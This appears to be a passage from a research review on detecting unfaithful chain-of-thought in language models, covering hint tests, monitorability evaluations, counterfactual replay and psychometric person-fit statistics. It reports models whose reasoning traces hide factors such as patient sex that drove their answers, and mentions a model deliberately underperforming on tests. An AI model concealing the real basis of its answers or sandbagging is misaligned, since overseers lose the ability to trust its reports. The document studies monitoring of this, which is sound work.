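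Averages like these can also reveal failures that no single trace would show. Bürger and colleagues had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 patient attributes, and removed one attribute at a time from the prompt. They sampled up to 2,000 traces per patient with each version of the prompt. Among patients for whom sex had a clear effect, it influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses on average, yet the traces almost never used it as a reason. This held even for cases the model almost never got right without a trace, so the traces in those cases were not just justifications for answers the model already had.

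Bürger and colleagues then took traces written without the patient's sex and inserted it only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the total effect, which suggests that sex influenced the diagnosis mostly by shaping the reasoning. A reader would have difficulty detecting this, since a trace influenced by sex may look like one that reached the same diagnosis from the laboratory values alone. The researchers therefore make claims only about sets of traces. They can say that about one in five or more of these diagnoses depended on an attribute the traces left out, but they can't identify which diagnoses those were.

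### How few questions survive

All of these calculations need a hint that has a real effect, but noise can look like one. If a hint does nothing, about half of the questions will still show a positive effect by chance. OpenAI's original tests kept every question with a positive observed effect. Late in one training run, the model had largely stopped deliberately underperforming, so the test for that behavior was scoring the monitor on noise, and monitorability misleadingly appeared to fall.

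The team's replacement, described in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), runs each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. It uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the question qualifies, which requires an effect at least 1.96 times its standard error, and the other 40% to calculate the score. Using the same runs for both would favour questions whose measured effects were large by chance, and so exaggerate the effects.

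In August 2026, outside researchers re-ran the hint tests on three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They repeated the filtering on 100 random resamples of the runs.

| Question set | Questions | Average share that qualified | Never qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 90 | 19% to 24% | 54 to 62 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 445 | 16% to 17% | 252 to 289 |
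| MATH (competition mathematics) | 500 | 3% to 5% | 437 to 461 |

The ranges are across the three models. OpenAI does not report a result if fewer than 10% of questions qualify, so the MATH results would be unusable by that rule. Few questions qualify partly because the hints are weak and partly because the number of runs is limited. When the filter uses 18 runs per condition, a hint that raised an answer's rate from 40% to 60% would usually fail to qualify, even though it swayed at least a third of the hinted answers.

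The remaining questions are also unusual, because the hint had a large effect on the model's answers to them. Comparisons between models again depend on the mix of questions, because different questions remain for different models. More runs would help with weak effects, and the number needed depends on how small an effect the tester wants to find.

A looser filter keeps more questions, but more of them show an effect only by chance. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, studied models that pass text through the same layers several times. They estimated the hint's effect on each question from four runs per prompt and kept every question where the estimate was positive. If a hint did nothing and the model gave the hinted answer half the time anyway, four runs with it and four without would still show a positive effect 36%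 of the time. For comparisons within one model family, they kept only questions with a positive effect at every setting, which at least meant that all settings were compared on the same questions.

### Questions the model could hardly guess

One way to label single outputs is to use questions for which *p*₀ is close to zero. A model will often choose the hinted option in a four-option question even without the hint, but it will rarely give a particular wrong answer by chance when an open-ended question has thousands of possible answers.

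BonaFide, a collection of labelled traces by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, includes a set built on this idea. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses a version in which each question comes with a hint pointing to an incorrect answer. The questions include obscure facts, very hard academic problems and medical diagnoses. The set keeps only traces whose answer follows the hint. The labels follow the rule of the hint test, and a trace that credits an invented source also counts as unfaithful.

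Without the hint, models gave the hinted answer only 0.9% of the time. If the hint raises that to 50%, the minimum attributable share is (0.50 − 0.009)/0.50, or 98%, and few labels will be wrong about the cause. Even with *p*₀ this low, the share also depends on how much the hint raises the rate. If a hint raised it only to 3%, the minimum share would be 70%, about the same as in the example with rates of 25% and 85%.

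This approach seems to be the best available answer to the labelling problem, but the outputs it produces are not typical. Of the 1,016 traces, 889 were unfaithful, so a detector that flagged everything would be right 87.5% of the time. A model that gives an obscure wrong answer because of a hint has few honest ways to justify it without citing the hint. In ordinary use, the model would often have considered a user's suggestion anyway, and a trace can give good arguments for it without mentioning that the user suggested it. A detector that learns to spot invented justifications in BonaFide might still miss such traces. Someone also has to decide whether each trace acknowledges the hint, and Young's classifiers disagreed about that.

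### Replaying the same random numbers

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to repeat a model's run with different text while keeping the random numbers used in sampling the same.

1. For every possible token, draw a random number from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and add it to the logarithm of the token's probability.
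2. Write the token with the highest total. Over many draws, this picks each token as often as its probability requires.
3. Save the state of the random number generator at each step.
4. Change some of the text and generate again with the same random numbers.

In one example, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. When "blue" is changed to "purple", an ordinary rerun continues with "Thanks for asking", while the replay keeps the structure of the original and continues with a sentence about lavender. Reusing the seed in an ordinary rerun would not produce the same result as the replay, because the rerun starts from a longer text and the random numbers would no longer line up with the same steps.

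The method can work without saved random numbers. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) start from a finished text and draw random numbers that could have produced it. An investigator with access to the model could do this for a suspicious output, then remove the hint from the prompt and replay the run with the same numbers. If the answer changed, the hint would appear to have caused the original answer.

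However, the result depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens, which the model's probabilities don't determine. Ravfogel and colleagues note that two causal models can predict the same results for every possible experiment but imply different outcomes for what would have happened in a particular case.

A question with two options, C and D, shows this. Suppose the answer is a single token, and the model gives C a probability of 25% without the hint and 85% with it. The sampler draws a number between 0 and 1. If the sampler always lists C first, it writes C for numbers below 0.25 without the hint and below 0.85 with it. If it lists the more probable option first, it still writes C for numbers below 0.85 with the hint, but without the hint it lists D first and writes C only for numbers from 0.75 upwards.

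If the number is 0.80, both samplers write C with the hint. When the same number is replayed without the hint, the fixed-order sampler writes D, so the hint changed its answer. The sampler that lists the more probable option first still writes C. Over all the draws that lead to C with the hint, removing the hint changes the answer in 71% of cases with the fixed-order sampler and 88% with the other, even though the model and its probabilities are the same. These percentages are the two ends of Tian and Pearl's range.

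Chatzi and colleagues prefer the Gumbel method because it is stable. If the original run chose token A over token B and the change makes A more likely relative to B, the replay will not switch to B. With only two options, the Gumbel method gives the same 71% as the fixed order. Stability is a sensible assumption, but it cannot be inferred from the model's behaviour. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the method mainly by its long use in research on decision-making. The stability guarantee can fail when the sampler considers only the most probable tokens, as it did in the experiments by Bürger, Fu and Wang and their colleagues.

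The choice of sampler hardly matters for some purposes. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), for example, replays random numbers to turn a piece of student writing into a version that would earn a different score, and any version close enough to the original will do. The choice matters more when judging whether a hint caused an answer, because different samplers can lead to opposite verdicts on the same output.

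A deployed model uses one particular sampler, so there is arguably a fact about what it would have written. Fu and colleagues accept that a replay can establish this fact when the mechanism is fully specified. But a trace contains many tokens, and once the replay departs from the original, the saved random numbers apply to different sentences, so the rest may be little more informative than a fresh run. Even a perfect replay could give a verdict that depends on the order in which a program lists its tokens, which has no bearing on whether the trace accurately describes the model's reasoning.

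## Person-fit statistics: how testing scores one odd answer sheet

Test psychologists have worked on flagging odd individual answer sheets since at least the 1970s, without needing to know what caused any answer. Suppose two students each get three questions right on a five-question test. One gets the three easiest right, and the other gets the three hardest right. Their scores are the same, but the second pattern is so strange that the score may not reflect what the student knows.

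Drasgow, Levine and Williams (1984), in *Appropriateness Measurement with Polychotomous Item Response Models and Standardized Indices*, list some ordinary ways this can happen. A student may have memorised answers in advance or copied them from a much stronger student. Another may lose their place on the answer sheet, put the answer to question 11 in the space for question 10, and get a run of easy questions wrong. A student can also get very easy questions wrong by interpreting them too creatively.

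Psychologists call such patterns aberrant responses. They first fit a model to a large sample of presumably normal answer sheets. A person-fit statistic then measures how unlikely each person's pattern of answers is under that model.

### The chance of a correct answer

The model usually comes from item response theory, which places each person's ability, θ, and each question's difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

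*P* = 1/(1 + exp(*b* − θ)).

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. Drasgow and colleagues used a version with two more numbers for each question. One measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker students, and the other is the chance that a very weak student gets it right, for instance by guessing.

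The theory also assumes that a person's answers are independent once ability is fixed, so the probability of a whole pattern is the product of the probabilities of its individual answers. For example, a person's chances of answering five questions correctly, from easiest to hardest, might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the pattern 11100 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.207. The pattern 00111 has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.00096, so the first pattern is 216 times as likely.

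### Guttman errors

The simplest way to score a pattern is to count its Guttman errors, which doesn't require these probabilities. The sociologist Louis Guttman studied scales on which anyone who gets a hard question right also gets every easier one right. A Guttman error is a pair of questions that breaks this rule because the person got the easier one wrong and the harder one right. The pattern 11100 has no Guttman errors, while 00111 has six, because each of its two wrong answers forms an error with each of its three right ones.

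Counting errors requires only an order of difficulty, which we can get from the share of test-takers who answered each question correctly. But the largest possible count is the number of right answers times the number of wrong ones, so on a five-question test it is 6 for a score of 3 and 4 for a score of 4. Counts for people with different scores are therefore hard to compare unless we divide each by its maximum. The count also ignores how far apart two questions are in difficulty. Missing a question with a 90% chance of a right answer and getting one with a 20% chance counts as one error, and so does missing one with a 60% chance and getting one with a 40% chance.

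### The standardized log-likelihood

The statistic that Drasgow and colleagues introduced, now called lz, uses the probabilities themselves. It starts from the logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern, the log-likelihood. With *X*ᵢ equal to 1 if answer *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *P*ᵢ the probability that it is right,

ℓ = Σ [*X*ᵢ ln *P*ᵢ + (1 − *X*ᵢ) ln(1 − *P*ᵢ)].

The log-likelihood is −1.573 for 11100 and −6.949 for 00111. It is hard to interpret on its own because its usual value depends on ability. Drasgow and colleagues calculated it for 464 students who took the 85-question verbal section of the SAT, the American college admissions test. The average was about −42 for students with an estimated ability near −1 and about −30 for the strongest students, so −42 was ordinary for the weaker students but quite low for the strongest.

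To correct for this, they subtracted the value that the model predicts for a person of that ability and divided by the standard deviation:

E(ℓ) = Σ [*P*ᵢ ln *P*ᵢ + (1 − *P*ᵢ) ln(1 − *P*ᵢ)]

Var(ℓ) = Σ *P*ᵢ(1 − *P*ᵢ) [ln(*P*ᵢ/(1 − *P*ᵢ))]²

lz = (ℓ − E(ℓ))/√Var(ℓ).

For the five questions, the expected log-likelihood is −2.672 and the variance is 1.128, so the standard deviation is 1.062. The pattern 11100 has an lz of (−1.573 + 2.672)/1.062, or about +1.03. The pattern 00111 has an lz of (−6.949 + 2.672)/1.062, or about −4.03. Low values indicate a poor fit.

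The table lists all ten ways to get three questions right. The last column gives the model's predicted share of each pattern among people with these probabilities who score 3.

| Pattern | Guttman errors | lz | Share of those scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11100 | 0 | +1.03 | 50.3% |
| 11010 | 1 | +0.27 | 22.4% |
| 11001 | 2 | −0.65 | 8.4% |
| 10110 | 2 | −0.65 | 8.4% |
| 01110 | 3 | −1.42 | 3.7% |
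| 10101 | 3 | −1.58 | 3.1% |
| 10011 | 4 | −2.34 | 1.4% |
| 01101 | 4 | −2.34 | 1.4% |
| 01011 | 5 | −3.10 | 0.6% |
| 00111 | 6 | −4.03 | 0.2% |

Guttman errors and lz put these patterns in nearly the same order, though lz separates 01110 from 10101, which have the same number of Guttman errors. Unlike that count, lz can also compare people with different scores.

Rewriting lz shows which answers make a pattern odd. Let *w*ᵢ = ln(*P*ᵢ/(1 − *P*ᵢ)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Then ℓ − E(ℓ) equals

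*W* = Σ (*X*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ)*w*ᵢ.

For 00111, the five terms are −1.98, −1.11, +0.16, −0.24 and −1.11. Missing the easiest question accounts for nearly half of the total. A question with a 50% chance of a correct answer has a weight of zero, because neither answer would be surprising.

A very low lz means the answer pattern is unlikely under the model, which can happen for many reasons. Drasgow and colleagues also tested a version that accounts for which wrong option a student chose and treats a blank as one more option. Among the 464 SAT students, 20 scored below −2.40, where a normal distribution would predict about 4. Eleven of the 20 had left at least 30 of the 85 questions blank. The researchers thought such students might spend too long on hard questions or be reluctant to guess, and that identifying and counseling them would help.

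### Why five questions are too few

To decide which answer sheets to flag, psychologists usually assume that lz follows a standard normal distribution among people who answer as the model predicts. A cut-off of −1.645 should then flag 5% of these people, and a cut-off of −2.33 should flag 1%.

With five questions there are only 32 possible patterns, so we can check this by adding up their probabilities. For the person in the example, the 5% cut-off would flag 6.9% of honest answer sheets and the 1% cut-off would flag 4.2%. The error is much larger for extreme patterns. A value of −4.03 or lower occurs in about one in 390 honest answer sheets here, compared with about one in 35,000 under a normal distribution.

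The distribution of lz is lopsided. The lowest values are below −4, but the highest is only +1.03, for the pattern 11100, which has the more likely answer to every question. The 32 patterns also share only 16 different values. Three patterns have an lz of −2.34, so moving the cut-off from −2.33 to −2.35 lowers the false positive rate from 4.2% to 2.4%.

Longer tests reduce both problems. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024), in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics*, show that lz comes very close to a normal distribution with 500 questions and known ability, but is visibly skewed with 12. They describe several corrections for skewness, including one by Bedrick from 1997. It replaces the normal probability of a value at least as low as *t* with

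Φ(*t*) − φ(*t*)γ(*t*² − 1)/6,

where Φ(*t*) is the area under the normal curve to the left of *t*, φ(*t*) is the height of the curve at *t*, and γ is the skewness of lz. In the five-question example γ is about −1.07, and the corrected probability for a cut-off of −2.33 is 3.1%. This is much closer to the true 4.2% than the normal curve's 1% is. With so few questions, though, it would be easier to list every pattern and choose the cut-off from the exact probabilities.

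### When ability comes from the same answers

The calculation so far assumes we know the person's ability. In practice, psychologists estimate it from the same answers they want to check, often by choosing the ability that makes those answers most likely. This tends to make the answers look more normal than they should. If a strong student has a bad day and misses several easy questions, the estimate of their ability falls, and the mistakes become less surprising.

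Drasgow and colleagues knew that the normal distribution was only an approximation, and called their argument for it "merely heuristic". When they simulated students who answered exactly as the model predicted, the 5% cut-off flagged between 3.0% and 4.7% of them, depending on ability. Among 3,478 real students, it flagged between 4.7% and 7.2%. Some of the real students may have given truly aberrant responses, and the model only approximated how they answered.

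In 2001 the statistician Tom Snijders proved that this problem doesn't go away on long tests, and worked out a correction for it. His formula requires several extra functions that depend on how ability is estimated. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives the correction more directly:

1. Write the error in the ability estimate, θ̂ − θ, in terms of the same differences *X*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ that appear in *W*.
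2. Work out how much this error changes *W*. On a long test, using θ̂ in place of θ changes it by about −(θ̂ − θ) Σ *P*′ᵢ*w*ᵢ, where *P*′ᵢ is how fast *P*ᵢ rises with ability.
3. Combine the two. The result is again a sum with one independent term for each question, so its variance is the sum of the separate variances.

After simplification, the corrected variance is

Var(ℓ) − Var(θ̂)(Σ *P*′ᵢ*w*ᵢ)².

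The corrected lz is *W* divided by the square root of this variance, with everything calculated at the estimated ability. The subtracted term can't be negative, so the true variance is never larger than the original formula's. This explains why earlier simulations kept finding that uncorrected lz varied too little. The uncorrected statistic flags too few people on long tests.

The size of the problem depends on the person. In the Rasch model, *P*′ᵢ is *P*ᵢ(1 − *P*ᵢ) and Var(θ̂) is approximately 1/Σ *P*ᵢ(1 − *P*ᵢ). On a long test made up of questions like the five in the example, the correction reduces the variance by only 4% for the person with probabilities from 0.9 to 0.2, and the uncorrected 5% cut-off flags 4.7% of honest answer sheets. A stronger student whose odds are four times as high on every question has probabilities of 0.97, 0.94, 0.86, 0.73 and 0.50. For this student, the correction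 halves the variance, and the uncorrected cut-off flags only 1.0% of honest answer sheets.

The difference comes from the weights. For the stronger student, no question has a negative weight, so a low *W* mostly reflects a low score, which a lower ability estimate can account for. For the weaker student, easy questions have positive weights and hard ones negative. These nearly cancel in Σ *P*′ᵢ*w*ᵢ, so *W* depends mainly on which questions the student got right.

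On short tests, the skewness of lz and the use of estimated ability push the false positive rate in opposite directions. According to Gorney and colleagues, uncorrected lz then flags too many people at strict cut-offs and too few at lenient ones. Snijders's correction accounts for estimated ability but not for skewness. Gorney and colleagues combined it with three skewness corrections and found in simulations that this controlled the false positive rate while still detecting aberrant responses reasonably well.

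Sinharay also found that a term in Snijders's formula is unnecessary. For some ability estimates, the formula shifts *W* before dividing by its standard deviation, and textbooks and software have copied this. Sinharay shows that the average of *W* approaches zero without the shift. To measure the shift's effect, he simulated a million honest test-takers for each of three test lengths. The table gives the share flagged by a 1% cut-off. The maximum likelihood estimate is the ability that makes the answers most likely, and the weighted likelihood estimate is an alternative to it.

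| Questions | Maximum likelihood | Weighted likelihood, with the shift | Weighted likelihood, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 36 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 72 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

Dropping the shift clearly helps on short tests. The shift can't explain the extra flags under maximum likelihood, where it is always zero, so those probably come from skewness. At a 5% cut-off, the version without the shift flags slightly too few people, 4.2% on the 12-question test. Sinharay expects many investigators of test fraud to accept this because a false accusation can do serious harm. He also advises them never to rely on a person-fit statistic without other evidence, such as seating charts, video or interviews.

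### Comparing one sheet with the rest of the group

Other person-fit statistics compare a person's answers with those of the other test-takers, without fitting a model of ability. Guttman errors are one example. Another is HT, which Klaas Sijtsma proposed in 1986. It measures how closely the questions a person gets right match the ones everyone else gets right.

Let *s*ᵢ be the share of questions that person *i* got right, *s*ⱼ the share that another person *j* got right, and *s*ᵢⱼ the share that both got right. Then

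HT = Σ (*s*ᵢⱼ − *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ) / Σ (min(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) − *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ),

where both sums run over all the other people. The numerator adds up how much more often their right answers coincide than they would by chance. The denominator is the largest value this could have, given everyone's scores. HT is therefore 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a person whose answers are unrelated to the group's.

Suppose four students have the patterns 10000, 11000, 11100 and 11110. A fifth student's HT is 1 with the pattern 11100 and 0.67 with 11010. With 00111, the numerator is −0.12 − 0.24 − 0.16 − 0.08 = −0.60 and the denominator is 0.60, so HT is −1.

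This is convenient when there are too few answer sheets to fit a model, or when no available model fits well. But HT depends heavily on who else took the test. Suppose four students who had leaked answers to the three hardest questions join the group, and all of them answer 00111. Another student with 00111 would now have an HT of 0.23, while an honest student with 11100 would have −0.03 and look anomalous. A model fitted to the same eight students could go wrong in the same way, because the leak would make the hard questions look easy. Investigators can avoid this by estimating the difficulties from an earlier group that had no access to the leak.

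HT also has no standard distribution for setting a cut-off. Investigators can simulate honest answer sheets to see how low HT usually falls, but the simulation requires a model, which HT itself does not. They can instead flag the lowest 5% of the group, but that rule flags 5% of people even if everyone answered honestly.

Group-based statistics need a reasonably long test as well. In simulations, *Influence of Test and Person Characteristics on Nonparametric Appropriateness Measurement* (1994) found that results became less stable as tests got shorter or their questions less reliable. It concluded that as few as 17 questions could be enough if they were sufficiently reliable.

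## How well aberrant-response flags work, and what carries over to language models

A cut-off that avoids flagging honest people is useful only if it also catches aberrant answers. On a real test nobody knows for certain who cheated, so researchers usually measure detection rates by simulation. They generate honest answer sheets, alter some of them, for instance by filling in right answers to hard questions, and count how many of the altered sheets a statistic flags.

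### How detection depends on the test

Gorney and colleagues simulated tests of 12, 36 and 72 questions. Some of the simulated test-takers had seen the hardest questions in advance, and others were too unmotivated to try on the easiest ones. The person-fit statistics detected more of these test-takers when the test was longer and when advance knowledge or low effort affected more of the questions.

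The rise can be steep. The person in the five-question example had chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of answering correctly. Here, the same person takes a longer test with equal numbers of questions at these five levels, has seen the answers to some of the hardest questions, and gets all of those right. If we know the person's ability, we can calculate exactly how often lz, the standardized log-likelihood, would flag them. The cut-offs below flag about 5% of honest sheets.

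| Questions | Honest sheets flagged | Detected if 10% of questions leaked | Detected if 20% leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4% | 11% | 25% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 20% | 56% |
| 40 | 5.0% | 36% | 94% |

Detection also depends on which questions leaked. If the person taking the 20-question test had seen the four easiest questions instead of the four hardest, lz would flag that person only 0.5% of the time, less often than it flags honest people, because right answers to easy questions make a pattern look more normal.

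The choice of statistic also matters. In 2003 George Karabatsos compared 36 person-fit statistics by simulation, and HT did best. It compares a person's right answers with everyone else's. *Adjusted Rasch Person Fit Statistics* found that HT clearly beat four model-based statistics on tests of 20 and 30 questions, but not on tests of 10.

A good cut-off for HT is harder to find. Linacre reports in *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic* that Karabatsos recommended 0.22, but that each dataset may need its own simulation to set the cut-off. In the earlier example where half the group had seen leaked answers, a cut-off of 0.22 would flag the honest student (HT = −0.03) but not the cheat (HT = 0.23).

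Meijer and Sijtsma (2001), in *Methodology Review*, concluded that sound methods exist for the Rasch model. For other models, most person-fit statistics do not follow their theoretical distributions on short and medium-length tests. *Comparing simulated and theoretical sampling distributions of the U3 person-fit statistic* found this for U3, whose false positive rates were too high or too low for practical use on many tests. U3 could still show which of two response patterns was less likely, so an investigator could use it to decide which answer sheets to look at first.

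A false positive rate that is acceptable for the whole group may also be wrong for the person under suspicion. *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* simulated cases where investigators fitted the wrong model to the questions. The false positive rate was greatly inflated at some ability levels, even though the overall rate looked reasonable. Applying a benchmark rate to a single output has the same problem.

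### The most any statistic could detect

In 1988 Michael Levine and Fritz Drasgow showed how to find the upper limit on detection for a given kind of aberrance. Their optimal indices use a ratio:

*R* = P(pattern | aberrant in the specified way) / P(pattern | honest).

The investigator flags the patterns with the highest ratios. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933), no other rule with the same false positive rate can catch more people who are aberrant in that way. Ability is usually unknown, so Levine and Drasgow averaged both probabilities over the abilities a test-taker might have.

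Suppose again that two of the four hardest questions on the 20-question test have leaked. lz detects 20% of the people who saw them. An investigator who knows which two leaked can do far better by looking only at those two. A cheat is certain to get both right, and an honest person has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance, so the ratio is 1/0.04 = 25 for anyone who got both right and zero for everyone else. Flagging everyone who got both right catches all the cheats and 4% of honest people.

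If the investigator knows only that two of the four hardest questions leaked, the ratio depends on how many of the four a person got right. Flagging everyone who got at least three right catches 36% of cheats and 2.7% of honest people. This is still better than lz, but much worse than knowing which questions leaked.

The limit can also show that cheating can't be detected reliably in a given case. An honest person has a 20% chance of correctly answering one of the hardest questions. If only one such question leaked, no statistic with a false positive rate of 5% could detect more than 25% of the cheats, even if the investigator knew which question it was.

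These limits apply only to the kind of aberrance the investigator specified. An index designed to detect leaked questions may miss someone who lost their place on the answer sheet. lz is worse at detecting leaks but can flag both problems. Sinharay recommends a more specific statistic when investigators know what they are looking for, as do Gorney and colleagues.

### What testers do with a flag

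You can't tell from a person-fit flag what went wrong. *Dichotomous mean-square fit statistics*, a manual page for the Rasch analysis program Winsteps, illustrates this with a statistic called outfit. For each question, the squared difference between the answer (1 or 0) and the predicted probability of a 1 is divided by the variance the model predicts. Outfit is the average of these results, so a typical person scores about 1.

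The manual lists answers to 16 questions from easiest to hardest. A careless person misses the first question, gets the next eight right and misses the rest, giving 0111111110000000. A lucky guesser gets the first seven and the last one right, giving 1111111000000001. Both score 8 out of 16 and have an outfit of 3.8. Another person, with special knowledge of some harder questions, has an outfit of only 0.9 and would probably escape notice.

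A person's overall score can hint at the cause of aberrant responses, but not establish it. According to *Diagnosing Person Misfit*, weak test-takers stand out through unlikely successes, which suggest lucky guesses or special knowledge, while strong ones stand out through unlikely failures, which suggest carelessness or a misunderstanding. Conijn's *Person-misfit in item response models* calls traditional person-fit measures "primitive" because they flag unexpected performance without helping to explain it.

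Testing bodies therefore investigate before they act. In one professional licensing exam with 1,644 test-takers, the organisers used statistical analysis and an investigation to conclude that 61 of the 170 questions had leaked and that 48 people had probably cheated. Gorney and colleagues later ran person-fit statistics on the same answers. The statistics flagged a much larger share of the 48 than of everyone else. Correcting for skewness reduced the flags among the others and still flagged everyone in the group of 48 whom Snijders's version of lz had flagged.

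This is encouraging, but the organisers had used statistics to find the 48, so the comparison may favour similar methods. The person-fit statistics also flagged more of the other 1,596 people than expected from their cut-offs. Gorney and colleagues suggest that some of these people cheated without being caught or answered oddly for another reason. A poor fit between the Rasch model and the exam could also have caused the extra flags.

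Survey researchers use person-fit statistics to find careless answers. In 2012 Adam Meade and Bartholomew Craig estimated that 10% to 12% of undergraduates who completed a long survey for course credit had answered carelessly. Some careless people answer at random, while others give the same answer to nearly every question. Researchers typically combine several measures because one may not catch both habits. *Comparing Person-Fit and Traditional Indices Across Careless Response Patterns in Surveys* tested three person-fit statistics against the usual screens, using simulations and surveys from 2,049 high school students. Survey researchers can tolerate more false alarms than an exam board, since discarding a good survey response does much less harm than falsely accusing someone of fraud.

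### Person-fit scores for language models

In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied a person-fit statistic to language models. They gave 71 models 100 exam questions on each of 11 medical topics. They then dropped questions that did not seem to measure the same ability as the others on their topic, which left 31 to 69 questions per topic.

For each topic, Luo and colleagues fitted an item response model, then calculated Zh, a standardized log-likelihood like lz, for every language model. They treated values below −1.96 as misfit.

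Weak models had more extreme low values, but some strong models also showed misfit. Among the weak models, misfit was most common in those that correctly answered at least three questions that fewer than 20% of models got right. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these models respond more to a question's format than to its content, but they acknowledge that their analysis of response patterns does not establish a cause.

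Guessing could explain some of it. The item response model had no term for guessing, so it predicts that a very weak language model will almost never get a very hard question right. But a language model that guessed blindly among four options would be right 25% of the time, and would get three or more out of ten such questions right 47% of the time. The item response model that Drasgow and colleagues used for the SAT allowed for guessing.

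Luo and colleagues also looked for models whose accuracy rose from one difficulty level to the next, when it should fall. This test seems too sensitive, because it flagged several models whose accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

The "person" in this study is one model on one topic, so a flag means that the model's right and wrong answers across, say, dozens of cardiology questions form an odd pattern. A hospital could not use the flag to identify which answers to distrust, because the person-fit score, like a benchmark rate, describes a group of answers. The models also had to reply with one letter and no explanation, so the study had no reasoning traces to judge.

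### Treating one output as the test-taker

To flag single outputs, the output would have to take the place of the person, and several checks on it would take the place of the questions. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a method for unfaithful traces, but we can work out what it would need. Four checks that researchers already use could serve as the questions:

- Remove a step from the trace and let the model answer from the rest. The output passes if the answer changes.
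- Paraphrase the trace and let the model answer from the new wording. The output passes if the answer stays the same.
- Cut the trace short and ask for an answer. The output passes if the model does not yet give its final answer.
- Run the prompt again without a suspicious cue, such as a user's suggestion. The output passes if the answer stays the same, or if it changes and the original trace credited the cue.

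A check's difficulty would be how often faithful outputs fail it, but ability has no good counterpart. Person-fit statistics flag inconsistent patterns rather than low scores, since a student who gets everything wrong may simply be weak. They would therefore miss an output that failed all four checks, although it is probably the one an operator would most want to catch. Comparing every output with the pass rates of faithful ones, without estimating ability, would fix this.

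We would need to estimate those pass rates, but suppose that faithful outputs pass each check 80% of the time, unfaithful outputs pass each one 40% of the time, and the results are independent. Then counting failures is the best possible rule, by the same argument Levine and Drasgow used.

| Checks | Failures needed for a flag | Faithful outputs flagged | Unfaithful outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
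| 4 | 2 | 18% | 82% |
| 4 | 3 | 2.7% | 48% |
| 12 | 6 | 1.9% | 84% |

With four checks, an operator has to choose between many false alarms and missing about half of the unfaithful outputs. Twelve independent checks would be much better but hard to find. Removing each step of a ten-step trace in turn gives ten results, but they would often agree because they come from the same trace.

The four checks in the list are unlikely to be independent either. If a question is so easy that the model can answer it without the trace, neither removing a step nor cutting the trace short will change the answer, so the output fails both checks even if its trace is accurate. In the extreme case where all four checks always agree, requiring three failures would flag 20% of faithful outputs instead of 2.7%, and 60% of unfaithful ones. The false alarms would also be concentrated on easy questions, so the overall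 false positive rate would be a poor guide for any one output.

Sinharay mentions a version of Snijders's correction for tests whose questions come in clusters, such as several questions about one reading passage. A similar correction could in principle work here, but it would need good estimates of how strongly the checks correlate in faithful outputs, and making those estimates again requires a set of outputs known to be faithful.

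If the answer stays the same when the model is rerun without the cue, the output passes whatever its trace contains, because the test checks the original trace only when the answer changes. In ordinary use, the operator may also not know which cue to remove.

### Finding a normal group

Test developers can usually assume that most people in their sample answered honestly. When enough people did not, the estimates of ability and difficulty become less accurate, and lz detects aberrant answers less well. *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* aims to correct this by improving the ability estimates over several rounds. This method probably still needs a sample in which most people answered honestly.

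No comparable sample exists for reasoning traces, because neither hint tests nor human labels can establish that a trace is faithful throughout.

People are not a suitable reference group for language models either. *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) gave a language model 14 questions from a digital skills survey that 6,245 Korean adults had answered, and had it respond as 1,300 different people. By the human standard, the model's answers were too predictable on 12 of the 14 questions. People chose the lowest answer 13.7% of the time on questions about mobile devices and 21.5% on questions about computers, while the model chose it at most 0.3% of the time. The study measured fit for each question rather than for each simulated person, but a cut-off based on human answers would clearly be unreliable for such a model.

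A more basic problem is that unfaithful traces may be the normal pattern. Shen and colleagues' annotators judged 33% of traces unfaithful. In the BonaFide traces, where models followed hints toward obscure wrong answers, the figure was 87.5%. If 80% of faithful outputs and 40% of unfaithful ones in that mixture passed each check, as in the table, the average pass rate would be 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.875 × 0.4, or 45%. A statistic based on this average would predict that only 4% of outputs pass all four checks. An output that passed all four would therefore look highly unusual, even though it would more likely be faithful than unfaithful.

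In simulations of human testing, however, *Influence of Test and Person Characteristics on Nonparametric Appropriateness Measurement* found that detection improved as the share of aberrant people in the group rose. Presumably enough people still answered normally to preserve the order of item difficulty. That order would not hold in a group like the BonaFide traces, but it might for models that rarely produce unfaithful traces.

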